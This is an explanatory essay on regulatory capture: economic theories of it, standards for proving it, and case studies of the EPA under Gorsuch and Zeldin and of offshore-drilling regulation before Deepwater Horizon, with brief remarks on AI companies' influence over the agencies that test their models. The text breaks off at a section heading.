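# Regulatory capture and the oversight of AI companies

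## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the regulated industry's influence. The outcome may be a statute, an agency's rule, or an agency's habit of not enforcing a rule. Critics have accused American regulators of being captured by the railroad, airline, broadcasting, banking and offshore drilling industries. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, because the government bodies that test AI models recruit from the companies that build them and depend on those companies for access.

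Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public. A regulator can serve the public badly without industry influence, because its staff are inexperienced or its information is wrong. An industry can also persuade its regulator because it is right, for instance by showing that a draft rule would cost a great deal and prevent few injuries. If a mine explodes after a missed inspection, and a lobbyist's diary is full of meetings with the inspectors' superiors, there is evidence of both harm and influence. To establish capture, someone still has to show that the outcome was worse than it would have been without the industry's efforts. Kevin Wei and co-authors used this two-part definition in their interview study of AI companies' influence on policy. Many people use the term less carefully. The law professor Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called the idea "much-abused"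 and pleaded for more rigor.

### From the railroads to a life cycle of agencies

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate the railroads. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railroads, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it got older.

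In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington published an article on the ICC whose title described the commission's condition as "marasmus", a wasting of the body. He argued that the commission had lost the broad public support of its early years and come to depend on the railroads for political backing, and that in return it favored them over truckers and barge lines. Three years later Marver Bernstein generalized this into a pattern of four stages. The first is a long gestation, during which reformers campaign for a law. In its youth the agency is combative but inexperienced, and it faces well-organized opponents. In maturity the public has lost interest, and the staff settle into routine and seek good relations with the firms they deal with regularly. By old age the agency mostly protects the industry's existing position.

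Huntington and Bernstein both drew on Olney's letter. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter records the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the outcome and gives no direct evidence that the commission behaved as he predicted. Bernstein's scheme also does not explain why the public's attention fades as an agency ages while the industry's does not.

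### Why five firms can outweigh 100 million people

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a safety rule costs five firms $200 million each and gives 100 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The total cost is $1 billion and the total benefit is $2 billion, so the rule is well worth having. But a firm that sees even a one-in-ten chance of blocking it could sensibly spend up to $20 million trying. A citizen who spends an evening reading the draft has probably given up time worth at least $20, and one more letter to the agency is very unlikely to change the result. Because the costs are concentrated and the benefits are diffuse, the agency hears almost entirely from the firms.

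In 1971 the Chicago economist Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, built a general theory on this asymmetry. He argued that voters decide rarely and on all issues at once, so they have little reason to find out about a policy that harms each of them slightly. An industry, by contrast, can offer a political party the votes and resources it needs. ProMarket (2021), an online publication on competition and regulation, traces part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organize more easily than large ones. In the example, five firms can agree on a joint campaign far more easily than a hundred million beneficiaries, each of whom would gain from a campaign even if others paid for it.

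Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this account, an agency doesn't have to start out independent and be captured later, because the industry wanted the regulation from the start. Stigler argued that firms mainly want the state to use its power to keep rivals out. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of half that sum would have pleased the refiners equally well if it hadn't attracted new refiners to share it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not approved a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 27,500 in 1943 to about 16,000 in 1958, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

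His statistical evidence was weaker than his prose suggests. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads specialized in long hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. When he tried to explain when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, as he admitted. One of the licensing results suggests a limit on industry's power. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, presumably because livestock farmers were a well-defined group of customers who could organize against licensing.

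Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Sam Peltzman softened the theory in 1976 by giving consumers some influence, even though they are badly organized. In his model, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers. Raising the regulated price gains support from firms but loses votes among customers, so the politician stops where a further increase would lose as much support as it gains. The price therefore usually settles somewhere between the competitive level and what a monopolist would charge.

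In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled capture as a firm rewarding an agency for withholding information from the legislature. Suppose the legislature sets a utility's price on the assumption that each unit costs $100 to make. The true cost is $80, and the firm sells a million units, so it earns an extra $20 million as long as the legislature doesn't learn the true cost. If the agency discovers it, as it is supposed to, the firm would be willing to offer favors or future jobs worth up to $20 million to keep the agency quiet. The legislature can counter this by rewarding the agency for reporting what it learns. It can also let firms keep less of the gain from low costs, which gives them less reason to buy the agency's silence but also less reason to become efficient. Capture in this model depends on the agency knowing something the legislature does not, which is common in technical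 subjects.

### Three routes from the industry to the regulator

Regulatory capacity means the money, staff, expertise, information and legal power that a regulator has to do its work. An industry can weaken it in three main ways.

The plainest way to weaken a regulator is to cut its money and staff. Suppose a firm saves $1 million by ignoring a rule and would pay a $5 million penalty if an inspector caught it. With a one-in-four chance of an inspection, the expected penalty is $1.25 million, so complying is cheaper. If the number of inspectors is halved, the chance falls to one in eight and the expected penalty to $625,000. Ignoring the rule is now cheaper than complying, even though the rule hasn't changed.

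The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, transfers expertise and information between them. When an experienced examiner leaves for a bank, the agency loses someone who knew that bank's problems, and the bank gains someone who knows how the agency picks its targets. Hiring from industry can add to the agency's capacity, since recruits bring current knowledge. But they may also remain loyal to former employers, and if they withdraw from every matter involving those employers (recusal), the agency has fewer people for the cases they understand best.

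Political pressure mainly affects an agency's ability to use its legal powers. Legislators who depend on an industry's support can summon the agency's head to hostile hearings or threaten its budget. They can also attach an appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids the agency to use money for a named purpose. The agency then keeps its authority on paper but cannot use it. A president can dismiss an agency head who offends an industry, unless the law provides removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Threats alone can deter an agency from acting. Carpenter and Moss point to models in which a regulator would like to serve the public but backs off for fear of political or legal retaliation.

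These routes often combine. For example, a firm's allies in the legislature may cut the agency's budget, and the agency's best people may then leave to work for the firm. None of these routes shows capture without evidence linking it to the industry, because legislators can cut budgets to satisfy voters who want lower spending and officials can change jobs for better pay to support their families.

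### Why an official might go easy on a firm

There are two opposed hypotheses about the revolving door. Most people suspect the first, future-employer leniency, which is that officials go easy on firms that may later hire them. If it is right, officials who later join industry should have been more lenient than colleagues who stayed. Their leniency should increase as they get closer to leaving, and be greater toward likely employers than toward other firms.

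Expertise signalling has the opposite effect. A bank or law firm hires a former official for their knowledge and skill, and the best evidence of both is a record of winning difficult cases. Ambitious officials should then be stricter or more skillful than their colleagues, and the strict ones should get the best jobs. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, a 1995 paper by Yeon-Koo Che, develops a version of this argument. A regulator chooses how much effort to put into understanding the firms, and if industry will later pay for that understanding, the prospect of a job raises the effort. The public gets better monitoring in the meantime. Che also allowed for collusion, in which an official buries a finding in return for a job. Even then, a government may do best to tolerate a little collusion, because an official has to find something before offering to bury it,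 which gives even a corruptible official a reason to investigate. Whether the public benefits overall depends on how much extra effort the prospect of a job produces and how many findings officials bury.

These hypotheses can both be true of different people, or of one person dealing with different firms. Which effect is stronger matters for policy, because a ban on later jobs in industry would remove both the temptation to be lenient and the reason to work hard that signalling provides. Economists have tried to separate the two effects using career records from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of securities markets.

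In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor Kwak (2014) added an explanation of capture that doesn't depend on job offers. Cultural capture means that officials adopt an industry's view because they share its background, social circle or sense of status. Kwak names three mechanisms: officials trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social networks. He draws on experiments in which the grouping or status was arbitrary. Swiss officer trainees randomly assigned to platoons by the army trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another experiment, players offered more money to people the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random.

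A trivia quiz is very different from a bank examination, but Kwak also has some evidence from the agencies. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the people lobbying regulators had often been regulators themselves. In 2010, when a team from the new federal consumer bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive there introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but turned out to work for the institution's existing regulator.

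If cultural capture is at work, leniency should spread through an agency, including to people who never leave it. It should vary with officials' backgrounds and how much time they spend among the firms, and persist even if officials are banned from taking industry jobs. It should weaken where equally familiar and well-regarded people argue the other side for consumers or workers. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, since people hold their beliefs for several reasons. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) said that the hard part of writing the chapter was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

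### Weaker rules, higher barriers, and elections

In Stigler's account, firms wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. Most of the recent accusations are instead that an industry wants its regulator to do less. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which firms save the cost of complying by getting a rule softened or its enforcement relaxed. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thinks the change is so large that the word "capture" has become misleading and might be retired. Carpenter and Moss keep it for both kinds, which seems right as long as anyone alleging capture specifies which kind, because the evidence and the remedies differ. Repeal may help the public if a rule mainly shuts out new firms, but if an industry has weakened a useful rule, repeal would remove the protection that is left.

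Capture that raises barriers to competitors still occurs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Peltzman's point that even rules with real safety benefits can favor large firms. Established companies can bear the high cost of proving a new drug safe and effective more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks closed or sold up under the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the charge to AI, arguing that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape rules written specially for new technologies and that these rules will entrench them. Uneven costs alone do not prove capture, because a fixed compliance cost weighs more on small firms regardless of who wanted the rule or what it is for. Showing capture requires evidence that large firms sought the burden in order to hurt small ones,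 or at least that the rule is heavier than its purpose requires. Philip Morris's lobbying for federal tobacco regulation during the 2000s comes closer to meeting this standard. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, finds it easy to explain as an attempt to make life hard for upstart competitors.

Elections also make capture harder to identify. A president may campaign on lighter regulation, win, and appoint agency heads who bring fewer cases. Firms benefit and may have hoped for this, but voters chose it. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied American mine-safety enforcement, which becomes stricter after accidents and later relaxes, a pattern critics had read as capture. They found that changes in political leadership and public attention to accidents had effects on enforcement that the industry's influence could not explain, and they described the lenient periods as "electorally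 sanctioned pro-business government". Carpenter and Moss therefore think that deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation initiated by an agency.

It is not always clear whether weaker regulation reflects capture or democratic choice, partly because industry money helps to elect politicians. An elected legislature acts within its powers when it votes to weaken a law. But an election does not repeal a statute, so an appointee who quietly declines to enforce a law still in force has a much weaker claim to a mandate, and it is reasonable to ask who wanted the law to go unenforced.

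### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

- an account of the public interest in the matter, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with the intent to produce the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

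Most accusations fail on the last of these. It is not enough to show that a firm had a motive, since every regulated firm has one, or that it gained. Stigler advised scholars to deduce a law's purposes from its actual effects, but the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so anyone looking for winners will always find them.

Kwak describes a credit card case that shows how demanding the standard is. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, alleging that its late fees broke California law. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant only South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card subsidiary, could limit the fees. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, while fifteen states, the bankers'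 association and the regulator backed Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

The rule clearly shifted policy towards the industry, and it looks terrible for an agency to propose a rule in the middle of a lawsuit that favors the bank it supervises. But this doesn't prove capture. A defender could argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper for everyone, which was at least arguable at the time. The regulator may also have reached its view simply by reading the statute.

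Closer study has weakened the evidence for some famous cases of capture. Scholars long cited the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting as a favor to existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found that broadcasters were split and that some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Radio engineers feared interference, and manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete. Carpenter and Moss could name only one American case that comes close to meeting all three requirements, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry into the airline business, and even in that case they call proof of the industry's role "elusive".

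A standard that almost no case meets can miss real capture, because firms do not usually write down that they intend to harm the public, and much of what they do to persuade officials leaves no record. Carpenter and Moss accept this risk and prefer it to the current habit of finding capture everywhere. Their preference suits scholars better than it suits a legislator who must decide this year whether to protect an agency's budget. For practical purposes, it makes sense to grade the evidence for each requirement and not to treat missing evidence as disproof.

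### Strong and weak capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation without cancelling it. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of their volume, Moss and Carpenter express this distinction using a rule's benefits (B), its costs (K) and the loss that capture causes (C). Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above the minimum that makes a rule worth having, and strong once it falls below. If that minimum is zero, capture becomes strong when C exceeds B − K.

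In the example of the five firms, B is $2 billion and K is $1 billion, so capture becomes strong when the loss, C, exceeds $1 billion. If the firms persuade the agency to accept a lighter version of the rule that costs them $100 million each and gives each person $12, the net benefit falls from $1 billion to $700 million. C is then $300 million, and the capture is weak because the rule is still worth keeping. If they instead get the rule reduced to a paperwork exercise that costs them $60 million each and gives each person $2, society pays $300 million for $200 million of benefit. C is then $1.1 billion, and the capture is strong because having no rule would be better. The original rule would be better still, which is why Carpenter and Moss recommend replacing the weakened rule rather than abolishing it when strong capture is corrosive.

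Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that weak capture is nearly everywhere. The studies in their volume support this for the agencies they examined, which were mostly American. But strong capture may seem rare partly because the standard of proof is strict, and nobody has measured C for more than a handful of rules. A later essay in ProMarket accepts the distinction but adds that weak capture still needs to be addressed. It also warns that capture of any degree is hard to measure.

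### Whether "the public interest" can bear the weight

All of this depends on being able to tell when a policy goes against the public interest, and critics doubt that anyone can. Wallach, the most insistent of them, argues that people disagree about how to weigh safety against cost or present jobs against future risks, and that politics exists to settle such disagreements. Calling an agency captured lets critics skip the argument about whether its policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy then appears to be serving the industry. Wallach faults even one of Carpenter and Moss's own contributors, Susan Webb Yackee, for inferring capture at the Department of Transportation from businesses' heavy and successful participation in rulemaking, without any account of what the public interest required. Her data could not show whether businesses had undue influence over the agency or had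 the better arguments.

This is a good objection to loose accusations, and Carpenter and Moss concede most of it in their first requirement. They do not claim to know what the public interest is, but they ask the accuser to state and openly defend an account of it, such as the purpose written into the statute, the repeated choices of elected majorities, or a calculation of costs and benefits. Opponents can then dispute that account and the facts separately.

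Sometimes the benchmarks conflict, and then a charge of capture cannot be settled. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco under a law meant for medicines. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the volume's contributors, treats this as a victory over capture. Wallach replies that the law, taken seriously, would have forced cigarettes off the market and might have created a chaotic black market, so someone with no sympathy for tobacco companies could have opposed the FDA's attempt.

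In other cases a regulator's decision fails every plausible benchmark. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Office of Thrift Supervision allowed IndyMac, a mortgage lender it supervised, to backdate an injection of capital so that it looked sounder than it was and escaped further restrictions. This was not the statute's purpose, no voters had asked for it, and it is hard to justify on cost-benefit grounds. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show what IndyMac did to get this permission.

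## The Environmental Protection Agency: budget cuts and industry appointees

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes and enforces most federal rules on air and water pollution, pesticides and hazardous waste. After promising to lighten regulation, Presidents Ronald Reagan in 1981 and Donald Trump in 2025 put critics of those rules in charge of the agency. Each time, the EPA lost at least a seventh of its staff within two years.

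### Anne Gorsuch's two years

Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch to run the EPA. She was a 38-year-old corporate lawyer who had opposed clean air and hazardous waste rules as a Colorado legislator. Several of her senior officials came from companies or industries that the EPA regulated. Robert Perry, the general counsel, had been a lawyer at Exxon. Kathleen Bennett, who ran the air office, had lobbied for the paper industry, and the chief of staff, John Daniel, had worked for the asbestos maker Johns-Manville. Rita Lavelle, who took over toxic waste, came from Aerojet-General, a rocket and chemicals company. She had begun her career working for Reagan when he was governor of California. Delaware Public Media (2022) reported that she was skeptical of the new waste cleanup law she had to carry out.

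The EPA's budget fell quickly at first. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, tracked the cuts in *Potential Impacts of Reducing the Environmental Protection Agency's Budget* (1982). For fiscal year 1982, which began in October 1981, Congress and the president agreed on an operating budget of $1.086 billion, 15 percent less than the year before. (That excludes the waste cleanup fund and grants for building sewage plants.) For 1983 the administration asked for another 12 percent cut. Congress cut only 4 percent, and added $10.5 million to keep 418 jobs that the administration wanted to eliminate.

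The EPA's ceiling on permanent full-time staff fell from 11,063 to 9,063 in two years, with few layoffs. The agency abolished 330 positions in 1981, and in April 1982 it stopped hiring from outside while about 60 people a month left. Gorsuch also told Congress that she planned to phase out the grants that helped states run their own environmental programs. Some states told GAO that they would consider handing air and waste programs back to the EPA if the proposed cuts went through, though the EPA would have had fewer people to run them.

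Enforcement fell too. During the scandal that followed, Maureen Dowd reported in *Time* that the hazardous waste enforcement staff had shrunk from 311 in 1981 to 75 in 1983. The EPA had also referred fewer civil cases against air and water polluters to the Justice Department, down from 200 in fiscal 1980 to 100 in the last year she counted. These declines look like leniency, but GAO auditors found no obvious impropriety in 43 cases that the EPA had withdrawn after sending them to Justice (*Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs*, 1982). They also found no sign that anyone had pressed staff towards a particular conclusion, although the clean air files lacked documents explaining the withdrawals. GAO judged only whether the procedures were reasonable, not whether the polluters deserved to be sued.

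The scandal grew out of Superfund, the federal program that cleans up abandoned waste sites and tries to recover the cost from the companies responsible. House committees wanted to see the EPA's plans for negotiating with those companies. According to Time, some EPA officials also said the agency was delaying a $6.1 million grant to clean up the Stringfellow waste site in California until after the November 1982 election, so that the state's Democratic governor, who was running for the Senate, could not take credit for it. John Dingell, who chaired one of the investigating subcommittees, was looking into this claim, which Gorsuch denied. She refused to hand over the negotiating documents, and the White House backed her with a claim of executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal papers from Congress.

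In December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold Gorsuch in contempt. The Justice Department sued to block the House's action and lost. Reagan fired Lavelle in February 1983, and Gorsuch resigned on March 9, when the White House agreed to give up the documents. That December a jury convicted Lavelle of perjury and of obstructing a congressional inquiry. She had lied about when she learned that Aerojet-General, her former employer, had sent waste to Stringfellow. A judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

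Reagan then brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head in 1970. Ruckelshaus came straight from Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with plenty of business before the EPA, and he is remembered for restoring the agency. According to EPA staffing records, which use a broader count than GAO's ceiling, the agency had 12,667 people in 1981, 10,832 in 1983 and 12,892 in 1986. A job in a regulated industry is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to what an appointee will do.

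### Enforcement month by month

*Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood, 1988) uses air pollution enforcement from 1977 to 1985 to test how much control elected officials have over an agency. It applies Box–Tiao models, which estimate whether a known event shifted a series of figures. The model first estimates how each month's figure depends on earlier months, so that the researcher does not mistake an ordinary upswing for the effect of politics. It then estimates how far the level moved after the event. For example, if an office that would normally take 100 actions a month takes 70 after a budget cut, the estimated effect is a drop of 30 actions a month. The model cannot separate the effect of the cut from that of anything else that happened at the same time.

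Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, describes the monthly pattern in Wood's data. Wood tracked the agency's monitoring of air pollution and its actions against violators. Activity jumped when Reagan took office and stayed high for several months under the new political appointees, apparently because staff expected cuts and wanted to finish cases first. It fell when the 1982 budget arrived. After Gorsuch resigned, it immediately returned to 1980 levels and kept rising. When Wood converted the figures to annual totals, the early increase disappeared, which made the agency look obedient.

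Wood concluded that elected officials have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them, and that such an agency can even move in the opposite direction from the one they want. The new managers did not reduce enforcement in their first months, but the budget cut did. Because Congress had approved the cut, staff lost both money and the hope that Congress would protect them, and either loss could have caused the drop in enforcement.

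Three years later, Wood and Waterman's *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991) compared the outputs of seven federal agencies over the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure. Appointments mattered more than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations. That finding does not easily explain the EPA's defiance in early 1981, but it is consistent with the agency's rebound in March 1983, when the main change was the person in charge. Both studies measure political control, but not what industry did to bring it about.

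### Staff and research since 2025

Lee Zeldin, a former Republican congressman, became Trump's EPA administrator in January 2025 and was still in office in December 2026. Several appointees who joined him in 2025 came from industry groups. Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, who took senior posts in the chemicals office, had both worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association. Kyle Kunkler went from lobbying for the American Soybean Association to a senior post overseeing pesticides.

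Staff left much faster than under Gorsuch. The *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet*, published by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees, lists 16,155 staff in January 2025 and 12,198 that September, a fall of 24 percent. The EPA's operating plan for fiscal 2026 provides for 12,312 full-time equivalents, the lowest figure in its records since 1984.

For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54.5 percent, but Congress enacted $8.8 billion, about 3.5 percent less than the year before. *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a critical report from a network of researchers called EDGI, pointed out that managers had made many of the cuts while Congress was still deliberating. In 1982 extra money from Congress had saved the jobs of people who still worked at the agency, but this time many employees had already left when Congress passed the budget.

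The administration asked for a similar cut for fiscal 2027, to $4.2 billion. About four-fifths of the reduction would come from grants to states and tribes, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026), and the rest of the agency's budget would shrink by 22 percent. The 17 percent cut that Gorsuch proposed covered only operating funds, so EDGI's comparison of it with Zeldin's 54.5 percent overstates the difference in what the agency itself would lose. Congress had still not finished its funding bills late in 2026, according to The Ritz Herald's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Most Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rules*.

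Zeldin also closed the Office of Research and Development, the agency's separate science arm. Its replacement, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, sits inside the administrator's office. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that an official acknowledged that the administration's priorities influence what the agency studies. *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Maureen Gwinn, a senior scientist in the new office, represented the administration at a House hearing that month. Any administration sets some research priorities, but the risk here is that the people who want a weaker rule can also decide whether anyone studies the harm it is meant to prevent.

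Mulkey (2026), in *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark*, found that the agency had published its latest air pollution data without the usual estimates of cancer risk. Current and former employees interviewed in Grist's *The fight for the heart of the US Environmental Protection Agency* worried about the Integrated Risk Information System, the program the rest of the agency relies on to assess how dangerous individual chemicals are.

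### Why scientists return more slowly than money

The EPA's science and technology account paid for the equivalent of 2,042 full-time employees in fiscal 2025. The 2026 plan provides for 1,174, a drop of 43 percent, while the account's funding rises slightly, from $722 million to $744 million. Part of the drop may reflect the agency moving scientists to jobs paid from other accounts, though staffing in its largest account also fell. For 2027 the administration wants 1,483 science posts, still 27 percent below 2025, with almost a third less money.

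Congress can restore funding for a post with one vote, but the agency needs much longer to rebuild lost experience. Suppose five scientists leave after an average of 15 years at the agency. Even if Congress funds their posts again and the agency fills them within a year, it has lost 75 years of experience and regained only what the recruits bring. It can hire experienced people from universities or companies, but they will not know the agency's past assessments or which of its methods have survived a lawsuit. They also know what happened to their predecessors. Managers fired Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher with 18 years at the EPA, for objecting to the closing of research projects, according to SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency’s Assault on Science* (2026).

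Gorsuch defended cutting grants to the states by saying that in a successful program, nobody has to pay for the same knowledge again every year. That is true of published standards and tested methods, but less so of the judgment needed to apply them to a new chemical or a disputed permit, because staff take that judgment with them when they leave. Her personnel director told GAO that relying on people to quit could cause shortages in key professions, because departures were more or less random.

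The recovery in the 1980s is partly reassuring, because total staff passed the 1981 level within three years of the low point. But the agency had laid off only about 1 percent of its scientists, so most of those who could train newcomers were probably still there. A later recovery was less complete. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement* (2025) reports that the enforcement office had about 3,200 people before the 2008 financial crisis, 2,400 under Trump's first administration and only about 2,700 under Biden. Other science agencies are also losing staff now, which makes it harder for the EPA to borrow or rehire experts from elsewhere in government. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) reports that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026.

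### Capture or an elected government's program

Both presidents had told voters that they would ease regulation. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health*, which criticizes the results, describes Zeldin's plan for 31 deregulatory actions as consistent with a campaign promise. To that extent, easing regulation was lawful political direction, not capture. The mandate for the staff cuts is weaker, because Congress, which was also elected, rejected most of the budget cut proposed for 1983 and nearly all of the one proposed for 2026. It also left in place the main pollution laws that the departed staff had enforced.

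The defenders also have a serious argument about cost. Zeldin maintains that the country can protect the environment and grow the economy at the same time, and that some rules do little for either. His example, in Hot Air's *The EPA Is Rolling Along and Rolling Things Back* (2026), is Arizona, where pollution from abroad can keep communities from meeting federal air standards no matter what they do. Legal Planet, which is critical of the administration, notes that pollution has generally kept falling despite two decades of weakening enforcement. Enforcement can also weaken under a president who doesn't want it to. The EPA inspector general's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021) traced a decline in enforcement between 2007 and 2018, mostly under Obama, in large part to falling resources.

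Gorsuch's case for state responsibility was reasonable in principle, because states already ran many of the programs and could charge polluters for permits. Ohio expected its air pollution fees to cover 38 percent of its program in 1982. But GAO also found that the Michigan Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of large industries had persuaded the state legislature to phase out its air fees, which were supposed to supply 62 percent of the state's share of funding. A state budget analyst doubted that the legislature would replace all the money. So responsibility moved to places where industry could cut off the funding. The Michigan episode is better evidence of industry influence than most of what happened in Washington.

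The evidence of capture at the EPA itself in 1981–83 consists largely of officials' résumés and a few episodes. In December 1981 representatives of Thriftway, a small refiner in New Mexico, met Gorsuch to ask for relief from limits on lead in gasoline, and people at the meeting later said she had indicated that the agency would not enforce them. But in October 1982 the EPA tightened its lead limits. Lavelle was convicted of lying about a conflict of interest, but that does not prove that Aerojet-General got an easier settlement. If officials delayed the Stringfellow grant to hurt a Democratic candidate, they abused their office to help their party, not an industry.

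The most specific allegation for 2025–26 concerns waivers for ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas widely used to sterilize medical equipment. Marc Boom, a former EPA adviser now at the Environmental Protection Network, summarized a *New York Times* investigation in Between The Lines' *Post Election, Can Democrats Restore EPA Regulations Decimated by Trump-GOP*. He said that companies only had to send an email to get a waiver, that officials pushed career staff aside, and that industry had a say when the agency rolled back the rule. Boom's group opposes the administration, and his account is secondhand. If it is accurate, it meets two of Carpenter and Moss's requirements for capture, industry action and a shift in policy towards what industry wanted. Showing capture would also require evidence that the waivers harmed the public, for instance from comparing the added cancer risk with any threat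 to the supply of sterile equipment.

The evidence that political connections help individual firms is firmer. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* compares connected and unconnected firms under the Clean Air Act, using close elections because luck largely decides whether the politicians a firm is connected to win. The two groups had similar emissions, and the EPA investigated them at similar rates. But the connected firms faced less enforcement and paid lower penalties, especially when their politicians could influence regulators. Since investigation rates were similar, the favors probably came afterwards, when officials decided how to handle the violations they had found.

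## The Minerals Management Service: inspectors and oil companies before Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas rose up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig above it. Eleven workers died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over the next three months. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's plans for the well. Five weeks after the explosion, investigators published a report on MMS inspectors who took gifts from oil companies, and Time's *The Minerals Management Service* said there was "no doubt" the agency had been captured.

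The evidence of misconduct is much stronger for the MMS than for the EPA under Gorsuch, but most of it comes from offices that had nothing to do with the Macondo well.

### Leasing, royalties and safety in one agency

Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982 after a federal commission found that the US Geological Survey could not manage the collection of oil royalties, according to the head of a watchdog group in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. The agency leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and wrote and enforced the safety rules. The public policy scholar Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts its staff at roughly 1,600.

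Collecting revenue could conflict with enforcing safety rules. Suppose a platform produces 10,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the royalty is one-sixth. The government then earns about $133,000 a day. If an inspector shuts the platform for a week to get a valve repaired, more than $900,000 in royalties is delayed until the oil is eventually produced. This year's revenue falls, and nobody can point to the accident that the repair prevented. Strict rules can also make companies bid less for leases. The MMS collected about $13 billion a year on average, and one lease sale in March 2008 drew $3.7 billion in winning bids, including BP's $34 million for the tract that contained Macondo.

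The agency already kept these tasks partly apart. Revenue staff worked mainly from Lakewood, Colorado, most of the offshore program's staff dealt with the Gulf, and each program had its own associate director. The inspectors who visited platforms did not collect royalties. The conflict arose mostly at the top, where the same leaders answered for both revenue and safety. (The Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and houses the government's AI testing center, has a similar mix of tasks.)

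In the Gulf, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities, or one for every 54, according to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, written after the spill. On the Pacific coast, ten inspectors covered 23 facilities. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), from the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, gives a higher count for the Gulf of about 4,000 platforms.

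### Gifts in the royalty-in-kind office

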